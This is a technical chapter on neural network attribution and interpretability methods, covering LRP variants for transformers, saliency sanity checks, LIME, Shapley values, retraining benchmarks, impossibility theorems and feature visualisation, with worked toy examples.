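Deep Taylor decomposition gives these rules a common derivation. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value there plus one term per input dimension:

R(x) ≈ R(x̃) + Σ_i ∂R/∂x_i (x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning R(x̃) = 0, the remaining terms divide all of R(x) among the inputs. The method applies the expansion to one unit at a time, treating the unit's relevance as a constant multiple of its activation.

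For h₁ the relevance is 2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero wherever x₁ = x₂. There are infinitely many root points, and each divides the same relevance of 2 differently:

| Root point | How to find it from (2, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | set every input to zero | 4 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | lower only the inputs with positive weights | 2 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | take the nearest root point | 1 | 1 |

The top row is the basic rule and the middle row is the positive-only rule. So the expansion shows that each rule is a valid way to divide the relevance, but it gives no reason to prefer one. Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2016 that the data should provide that reason. Choosing zero as the root point assumes that the input contains no noise, and choosing the nearest root point assumes that the signal lies along the weights. They proposed moving towards the root along the unit's pattern instead,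 an idea that later became PatternAttribution.

### Attention and normalisation layers

Current language models are transformers, and many image classifiers are too. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors that the layer computes from the token's current vector. With these vectors as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, attention takes three steps:

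Z = QKᵀ/√d, A = softmax(Z), O = AV

The entries of Z measure how well one token's query matches another token's key, and d is the dimension of these vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output for a token is the average of the values, weighted by that token's row.

The rules above assume that a unit multiplies activations by fixed weights, but in O = AV both factors are activations. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, a total of 4. Softmax causes a different problem because its outputs are positive even when every entry of Z is zero. All the contributions are then zero, so the relevance cannot be divided in proportion to them.

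Normalisation layers lose even more relevance. They subtract the mean of a token's vector and divide the result by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged, and gradient times input sums to almost zero. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report a loss of 99% of the relevance for typical settings.

In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a simple repair, now known as CP-LRP, that treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. The remaining steps are then linear, so the usual rules apply. But queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another.

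AttnLRP keeps the constant standard deviation but passes relevance through the attention weights:

- For a product of two activations, each factor gets half of the relevance. In the example above, the attention weight and the value get 1 each.
- For softmax, it uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which gives R(z_i) = z_i (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_k R(A_k)).

The softmax rule applies gradient times input to that layer alone, and it does not conserve relevance. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this loss of relevance by comparing it with the effect of a bias. Softmax gives non-zero outputs even when its inputs are zero, so part of its output is not caused by any input, and that part may absorb some of the relevance.

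Achtibat and colleagues tested the method by replacing tokens or image patches in order of attributed relevance, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. Each score below is the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, so higher is better.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
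| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient times input did little better than chance on the language model. On the vision transformer, almost all the improvement came from the gamma rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. Passing relevance through the attention weights added only another 0.13. The attention rules made a larger difference on the language model, since both versions used the epsilon rule there.

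Relevance propagation also gives every hidden unit a score, like the 2 and 3 in the small example. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to study why Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic". Unit 3948 in layer 17, which activates on text about cold, was among the most relevant. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The amplification alone could have caused that, so the result reveals little about how much the original answer depended on unit 3948.

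### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines which word should be relevant. BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 scored two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and the attribution methods explained the difference between the two scores. An attribution did well if its positive relevance fell on the verb's subject. The test uses real sentences, while earlier tests often relied on short templates. It still assumes that the model uses the subject to determine whether the verb is singular or plural. If the model relies on another word, an attribution that correctly identifies that word scores lower.

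*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) challenges AttnLRP more directly, by showing that AttnLRP's product rule depends on how a programmer writes the multiplication. For y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. The function and inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't justify the difference. Treating the whole product as one step would give each input a relevance of 8. To address this problem, You and colleagues suggest handling larger blocks of the attention layer together.

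They then trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits and multiplied its matrices in both orders, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The AttnLRP attributions for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both because it depends only on the function.

On BERT, You and colleagues compared each method with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. For the two-unit network, these scores are the (4, −1) found earlier. The table shows each method's correlation with the leave-one-out scores, and the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, for short film-review sentences (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB).

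| Method | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, because CP-LRP, which skips this rule, agrees better with leave-one-out. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers. The evidence is strong only for the short sentences, since the correlations for whole reviews are practically equal.

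Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. In the product example it gives 24 to each input, or 72 in total, and for whole reviews its gap is less than half that of either LRP variant. A long review may praise a film in several places, so removing any one word changes little, even if the words together matter a great deal. The table does clearly show that integrated gradients performed poorly on BERT by both measures.

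Newer work extends the rules to more kinds of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines them for individual tensor operations, so they need not be rewritten for every type of layer. *HiLRP* (2026) sorts the attention mechanisms of vision transformers into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products, normalisation or gating, and aggregation. Any mechanism built from these has a rule that conserves relevance. Researchers still do not agree on how to treat softmax, however. *HiLRP* holds its denominator constant, AttnLRP linearises the whole function, and CP-LRP skips it. Checking that relevance is conserved cannot show which treatment is right. It cannot reveal the problem with products either, because splitting relevance equally conserves the total regardless of the order of multiplication.

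Speed has become a concern as models write longer answers. Achtibat and colleagues could present AttnLRP as fast because it needs about one backward pass, while removing tokens one by one needs a forward pass for each. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which looks for the image regions that influence each part of a model's written reasoning, lists the same backward pass as slow. Explaining a thousand output tokens separately would take a thousand backward passes.

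### Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by computing heatmaps for a trained network, replacing its weights with random numbers and computing the heatmaps again. If a heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reveal what the network learned.

The main version started at the output layer and randomised one layer after another down to the input. Another randomised each layer on its own. The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers compared heatmaps using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and two measures of visual similarity.

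In a companion test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Result when the weights were random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | changed: passed |
| Grad-CAM | changed: passed |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changed: failed |
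| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changed: failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs changed at once, but the outline of the object remained |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Both methods gave crisp pictures that looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no network.

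Gradient times input gave a mixed result because it assigns zero to any input that is zero, whatever the network's weights are. This happens to x₂ in the two-unit network at x = (2, 0). It also happens to the black background around a white digit, so the digit keeps its shape even when multiplied by random numbers. Rank correlation between signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on how one compares the heatmaps, and people looking at a heatmap mostly notice the outline.

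The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and reported that the classifier's heatmaps changed greatly once all blocks had random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how much one can conclude when a method fails a sanity check, arguing that the outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. It highlighted the object that the network had learned to classify, and the heatmaps of a random network looked different. In an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

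This rules out the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether, but it does not show that the method is reliable. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input under certain conditions. The experiments with two objects do not refute that finding.

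*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified reacted to random weights, in line with the original result. The attributions also became worse at predicting changes in the network's output from the second or third randomised layer onwards, possibly because random weights make the function less smooth and its gradients noisier. The paper warned that this behaviour depends on the randomisation technique. A heatmap could therefore change because randomising the weights made the function less smooth, and not because the method had captured something the trained network had learned.

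Passing the test is weak evidence. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear model also passes, since it consists of the weights. Yet those weights can be as large for a suppressor as for an informative input.

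## Explaining one classification by removing inputs

Gradients and relevance rules require access to a network's weights. One can explain a classification without this access by removing part of the input, running the network again and recording how the class score changes. This works for any model that returns an output. However, a network cannot run with an input missing, so one must replace the removed part with something, and the attributions depend on the replacement.

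The two-unit network from the previous section is small enough to try every removal. With zero as the replacement, the input x = (2, 1) leads to four scores:

| Inputs kept | What the network receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0) | 6 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (2, 1) | 5 |

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values combine these four numbers in different ways.

### Occlusion

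Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. For the two-unit network, this gives the leave-one-out scores (4, −1) from the previous section. They sum to 3, although the network's score is 5.

Removing a single pixel from a photograph rarely makes a visible difference to a classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, therefore slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. The size of the square affects a heatmap of these outputs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and recommends 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth results.

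Occlusion can miss inputs that duplicate each other. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs and both are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1. Occlusion then gives each input an attribution of 0, even though setting both to zero would reduce the output to 0.

### LIME

LIME removes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described it in four steps:

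1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture. A mask z of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
2. Draw random masks, delete the absent words or grey out the absent patches, and run the model on each altered input.
3. Give each result a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
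4. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with at most K non-zero coefficients φ_i.

The coefficients φ_i are the attributions. The two-unit network has only four masks. If each removed input halves a mask's weight, the fit gives (4.67, −0.33). A very small σ brings the result close to occlusion's (4, −1), while equal weights give (5, 0). The width σ therefore affects whether x₂ appears to count against the class. There is no correct width without a definition of which features LIME should highlight. Haufe and colleagues object that Ribeiro and colleagues never give one, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance.

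Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If the model is strongly curved even near the input, there may be no linear model that describes it well, though the error of the fit can reveal this. The choice of parts also restricts what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of patches will explain why.

Even so, one experiment shows how useful LIME can be. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. This was consistent with the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

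LIME must run the model many times. In 2016, it took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n input dimensions, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the subset S are present. Suppose the inputs arrive one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in output when it arrives:

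φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two inputs can be added in two orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output by 6 and x₂ then lowers it by 1. If x₂ comes first, it raises the output by 1 and x₁ then raises it by 4. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders gives the Shapley values, (5, 0). Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and the basic relevance rule all gave (6, −1), which matches occlusion for x₂ but is higher for x₁ than both occlusion and Shapley values.

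The Shapley value of x₂ is zero even though the network uses x₂, because its effects of +1 and −1 cancel in the average. However, Shapley values handle duplicated inputs better than occlusion does. For the model that outputs the larger of two inputs, each input has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used results from game theory to show that, once one has fixed v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

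- **Local accuracy:** the attributions, plus the output with no inputs present, sum to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is already absent gets zero.
- **Consistency:** suppose the model changes so that adding an input raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. That input's attribution must not fall.

Occlusion violates local accuracy because its attributions, 4 and −1, sum to 3 instead of 5. Integrated gradients violates consistency. The function 3x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ produces the same four scores as the two-unit network, so consistency requires the same attributions for both. Integrated gradients gives (5, 0) for the function but (6, −1) for the network.

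The calculation requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets. That means 256 model runs for the eight properties of a concrete mix, more than a billion for 30 inputs, and an impossible number for the 150,528 input dimensions of a photograph. Lundberg and Lee's framework, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), includes several shortcuts:

- Sampling draws some of the possible orders at random and averages over those.
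- Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to masked inputs, as LIME does, but gives a mask with k inputs present the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of masks of that size. With all masks, the fit returns the exact Shapley values, and with a sample it approximates them. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the fit has to match the model there.
- Linear SHAP applies to linear models with independent inputs, where the Shapley value is simply w_i(x_i − E[x_i]).
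- Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them in a backward pass. It treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear, so it is fast but approximate.

### What takes the place of a missing input

If occlusion replaces x₂ with 2 instead of 0, the score falls from 5 to 4, and the attribution of x₂ changes from −1 to +1. Both attributions are correct, because x₂ = 1 gives a lower score than x₂ = 0 and a higher score than x₂ = 2. For pictures, researchers soon tried alternatives to the grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 version that fills the square with random pixel values.

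One can also average f over values of the absent inputs drawn from the data, instead of choosing one baseline. *Marginal sampling* draws these values independently of the remaining inputs, so v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest). *Conditional sampling* draws them only from cases that match the remaining inputs, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The difference shows up if the data for the two-unit network contain only the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 0), equally often:

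| Replacement | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | (5, 0) |
| Marginal sampling | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 5 | (2.5, 0) |
| Conditional sampling | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (1.25, 1.25) |

Marginal sampling runs the network on (2, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Conditional sampling avoids these combinations, but it gives both inputs equal credit because each can be inferred from the other.

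Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional versions of v agree only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but assume independence so they can use marginal sampling, which is easier. When inputs are correlated, a program that uses this shortcut does not compute SHAP values as they define them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe attributions from marginal sampling as "true to the model" and those from conditional sampling as "true to the data", and say that the choice between them depends on the application. If a model uses only one of two identical thermometers, marginal sampling gives the other a score of zero, whereas conditional sampling splits the credit equally between them.

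The argument for conditional sampling is that a model's output for an impossible input matters little. No training example shows what the output should be for a 12-year-old with 20 years of work experience. Two models could give the same output for every realistic applicant but different outputs for this one, and marginal sampling could then explain the same decision differently. But conditional sampling requires estimating the conditional distributions, which is difficult with many inputs.

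To check whether a model uses a particular column, an auditor still needs marginal sampling, because conditional sampling cannot distinguish that column from an unused duplicate. Conditional sampling also gives credit to suppressors such as the second microphone, which scored 0.2 because adding x₂ = 2 after x₁ = 3 raises the expected output from 0.6 to 1.

### Inputs that guarantee the class

Another approach considers every possible replacement instead of choosing one. A subset S of the inputs is *sufficient* if keeping their values guarantees the class, whatever values the other inputs take within their allowed ranges:

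class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with x′_S = x_S

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use a small network that can illustrate this. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network outputs class A if h₁ ≥ 4h₂. For x = (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is A. Keeping the value of only one input does not guarantee this class. For example, keeping only x₃ = 3 allows the input (0, 4, 3), for which h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so the class is not A. Keeping any two inputs is sufficient. For example, if x₁ and x₃ keep their values, the sum inside h₂ is x₂ − 4, which cannot be positive, so h₂ is 0 and the class is still A.

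There are therefore three equally short explanations, each leaving out a different input. Earlier programs released the inputs one at a time and checked after each step whether the class could change. The order determined which explanation they found, and larger inputs required more checks.

Each check also takes a lot of computation. A logical solver has to prove that no permitted input leads to another class, and it must consider two cases for every ReLU unit, active and inactive. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the number of cases by recording which units are active at x and requiring them to stay that way. In the example, this gives the conditions 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, which already guarantee class A. These conditions cover every input that the three pairs cover and express a relationship between the inputs, which a list of inputs cannot express.

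Fixing every unit can be too restrictive. A hybrid version finds a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently, and fixes only the units that don't switch on or off between the two inputs. The solver then has to check both cases only for the units that do switch.

The tests of the new methods used 100 inputs from each of five datasets. The networks had 50 units per hidden layer and up to 14 layers for pictures or 8 for medical tables. An earlier method that encoded the whole network directly never finished within the time limit on networks with more than four layers. Fixing all units worked best on the medical data and traffic signs, but ran out of time on deeper networks for the other two picture datasets. The hybrid version usually came first or second. The new methods were much faster on pictures than VeriX, a leading program for finding sufficient subsets, but VeriX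 was slightly faster on the heart-attack data.

These explanations can take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX, so people need another program to interpret them. The networks are also tiny compared with VGG-16. The guarantee has to hold for pictures of pure noise as well as for real photographs, so an explanation may include pixels that matter only for unrealistic pictures.

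### Deletion tests and retraining

Removing the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest can also test the method, as it did for PatternAttribution and AttnLRP. In such deletion tests, however, the output may fall simply because the altered pictures look unlike anything in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could not use it.

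Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They calculate attributions for every training and test picture, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch. If the attributions identify informative pixels, these networks should be less accurate than networks trained after random removal. They compared 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each condition.

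The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 15 noisy copies of a picture, did worse than a single gradient. Two variants clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

However, a retrained network is no longer the network whose decisions one wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore shows how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. It has 16 inputs:

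x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is the sign of z, and a is non-zero only for the first four inputs, so only they contain the signal. The researchers deliberately ranked the other 12 highest. A deletion test without retraining gave this ranking a good score because accuracy fell quickly, whereas ROAR, which retrains the model, showed no loss until all 12 inputs were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But the disturbance η reaches all 16 inputs, so the 12 are suppressors, which the original model uses to cancel it. Removing them harms that model, but a new model can cancel η using the remaining four. The deletion test therefore correctly showed that the original model relies on the 12 inputs, and ROAR correctly showed that the label can be predicted without them.

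ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, without using any information about a model to choose which half. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28.2% for a random rectangle.

They then blurred the heatmaps of existing methods before running the ROAR test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later test designed to reduce distortions from the removal procedure. A better score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap describes the network more accurately.

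### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help a rejected applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that many popular methods cannot answer such questions reliably without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. They are *complete*: as with integrated gradients, the attributions sum to f(x) minus the baseline's output, or its average if there are several baseline inputs. They are also *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. There are two assumptions:

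- The input in question can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood one is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions. For any behaviour near x that one wants to detect, the class includes functions that behave this way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

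A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0, so f(x) = x gets an attribution of 1. g(x) = 3ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at x = 1, so it also gets 1. Increasing the input from 1 raises f and lowers g, even though both have the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

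The formal result concerns any rule that uses an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its probability of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients and SHAP do satisfy both requirements, but their attributions are not necessarily informative about nearby inputs.

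Training may never produce the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple functions axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. For some baselines, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope at x = 1 for 25% to 50% of these functions.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they tested how well attributions predicted whether an input should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did on images. The image results are weak evidence about heatmaps of whole objects, because the test changed one pixel at a time.

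Several approaches still work despite the theorem. All of these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right answer whenever it exists. For larger changes, one can run the model on many nearby inputs and look at the outputs. If there is a limit to how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a sensitive input approaches zero with more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is practical only for a specific question about a few of them.

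*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs. It reports another impossibility result, in which separate scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that group scores can overcome the problem. In the two-unit network, the Shapley values (5, 0) predict a score of 5 when only x₁ is present, but the true score is 6. Giving 6 to x₁, 1 to x₂ and −2 to the pair reproduces all four scores. With more inputs, one has to choose which groups to score, because the number of possible groups also grows as 2ⁿ.

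## Finding the inputs that activate a unit most

Attribution methods score the dimensions of a given input, but describing a unit requires finding informative inputs first. Researchers usually look for inputs that activate the unit most, either by searching a collection of existing inputs or by constructing a new one through optimisation.

### Searching a dataset

The simpler approach is to run the network on every input in a probe dataset, record the unit's activation a_j(x), and look at the nine or ten inputs with the highest activations. For a convolutional unit, one can rank the inputs by the average or maximum of its activation map. A single pass through the dataset is enough for every unit in the network, and the method works as well for sentences as for pictures.

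Top examples contain much more than the feature that activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that dog eyes usually appear in dog faces, so a set of dog photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Top examples also leave out inputs that activate the unit only moderately, although these activations can also affect the network's output.

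### Optimising an input

Activation maximisation starts from an input, usually random noise, and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

x ← x + η ∂a_j/∂x

Here η is the step size. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation. In principle it can separate the eyes from the face, because the optimisation can change any pixel and keeps only what raises the activation.

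For a ReLU unit without a bias, doubling the input doubles the activation, so there is no maximum. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the input's length, but that doesn't make the resulting picture readable. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) notes that plain optimisation produces pictures that look like noise. Most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph, and the network wasn't trained on them.

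Researchers therefore add a penalty, called a regulariser:

x* = arg max [a_j(x) − λΩ(x)]

Ω(x) might measure the differences between neighbouring pixels, to penalise grainy pictures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One can also shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step. A fine pixel pattern that activates the unit only in one exact position then does little to raise the activation. Another option is to use a generative model G, a network that turns a short vector z into a realistic picture, and search for the z that maximises a_j(G(z)).

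*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) fits a linear map from the activations in a classifier's last hidden layer to the vectors from which the generative model StyleGAN-XL produces pictures. One can then vary a single unit's activation between its lowest and highest observed values and see how the generated picture changes, without optimising a picture for each unit. This is fast enough for thousands of units. However, the generator tends to produce a realistic picture even for a combination of activations that no photograph would cause, so realism is not evidence that the picture is accurate.

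### What the two searches find in the two-input model

In the two-input model, the first microphone records the speaker's signal plus fan noise, x₁ = y + e, and the second records only the noise, x₂ = e. The unit subtracts x₂ from x₁ to recover y. Among inputs of length 1, activation maximisation returns the filter direction, (0.71, −0.71), with an activation of 1.41. The real inputs for which the unit outputs 1 have an average of (1, 0), because the fan noise averages out. The optimised input therefore describes the unit's weights, while the average describes what the data look like when the unit is active.

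A single top example can differ from both. When y = 3, the input is (7, 4) if e = 4 and (1, −2) if e = −2. Someone who saw only (7, 4) might conclude that the unit responds to loud sound in both microphones. The average of nine inputs with the same y still contains fan noise with a standard deviation of 0.67.

The model also shows how a regulariser affects the result. With the penalty Ω(x) = ½‖x‖², which treats all directions alike, the best input is w/λ, so it points along (1, −1). Suppose the penalty instead measures how improbable an input is. If y and e are normally distributed, a suitable choice is

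Ω(x) = ½ xᵀCov(x)⁻¹x

and the best input becomes Cov(x)w/λ, which points along (1, 0). The unit is the same, but optimisation now returns the pattern instead of the filter. A penalty or generator that favours realistic pictures has a similar effect. It adds information about the data, and one cannot tell by looking at the picture which parts come from the unit.

### Averaging over random noise

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with real neurons, whose weights they could not read. One of their solutions was to show an animal random noise, record the neuron's response to each noise image and average the images, giving more weight to those with stronger responses. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied this method, spike-triggered averaging, to artificial units:

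μ = Σ a(x_n)x_n / Σ a(x_n)

The noise must vary equally in every direction, as it does when all pixels are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. For a unit that passes one weighted sum through ReLU, μ then points along the weights. If the two-input unit has a ReLU and receives noise of variance 1, the average is (0.89, −0.89). With the real microphone data, again assuming normal distributions, the same formula gives (1.25, 0). The average therefore shows the filter when the inputs are noise and the pattern when they are real. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix recovers the filter direction from real inputs too.

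The method can also describe a whole classifier. Borji and Lin fed a million noise images to a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images it assigned to each class. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like the digits. When used as templates to classify real digits, the ten averages were 25.8% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Averages from logistic regression, a simpler classifier, did not look like digits but were 47.6% accurate, so how recognisable an average looks is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

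In another experiment, half the zeros in the training data had a small cross in the corner and were labelled as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly, but the noise averages were bright where the cross had been. Searching through clean test digits could not have revealed the cross's effect, because none of them contained a cross.

The method was much weaker on larger problems. The averages for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, did not resemble their classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, templates made from a million patterned noise images were at best 0.18% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network that gave this result never chose 564 of the classes. The noise images were much smaller than the pictures the networks had trained on, so this test may understate what the method can do.

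### Can people use the pictures to predict activations?

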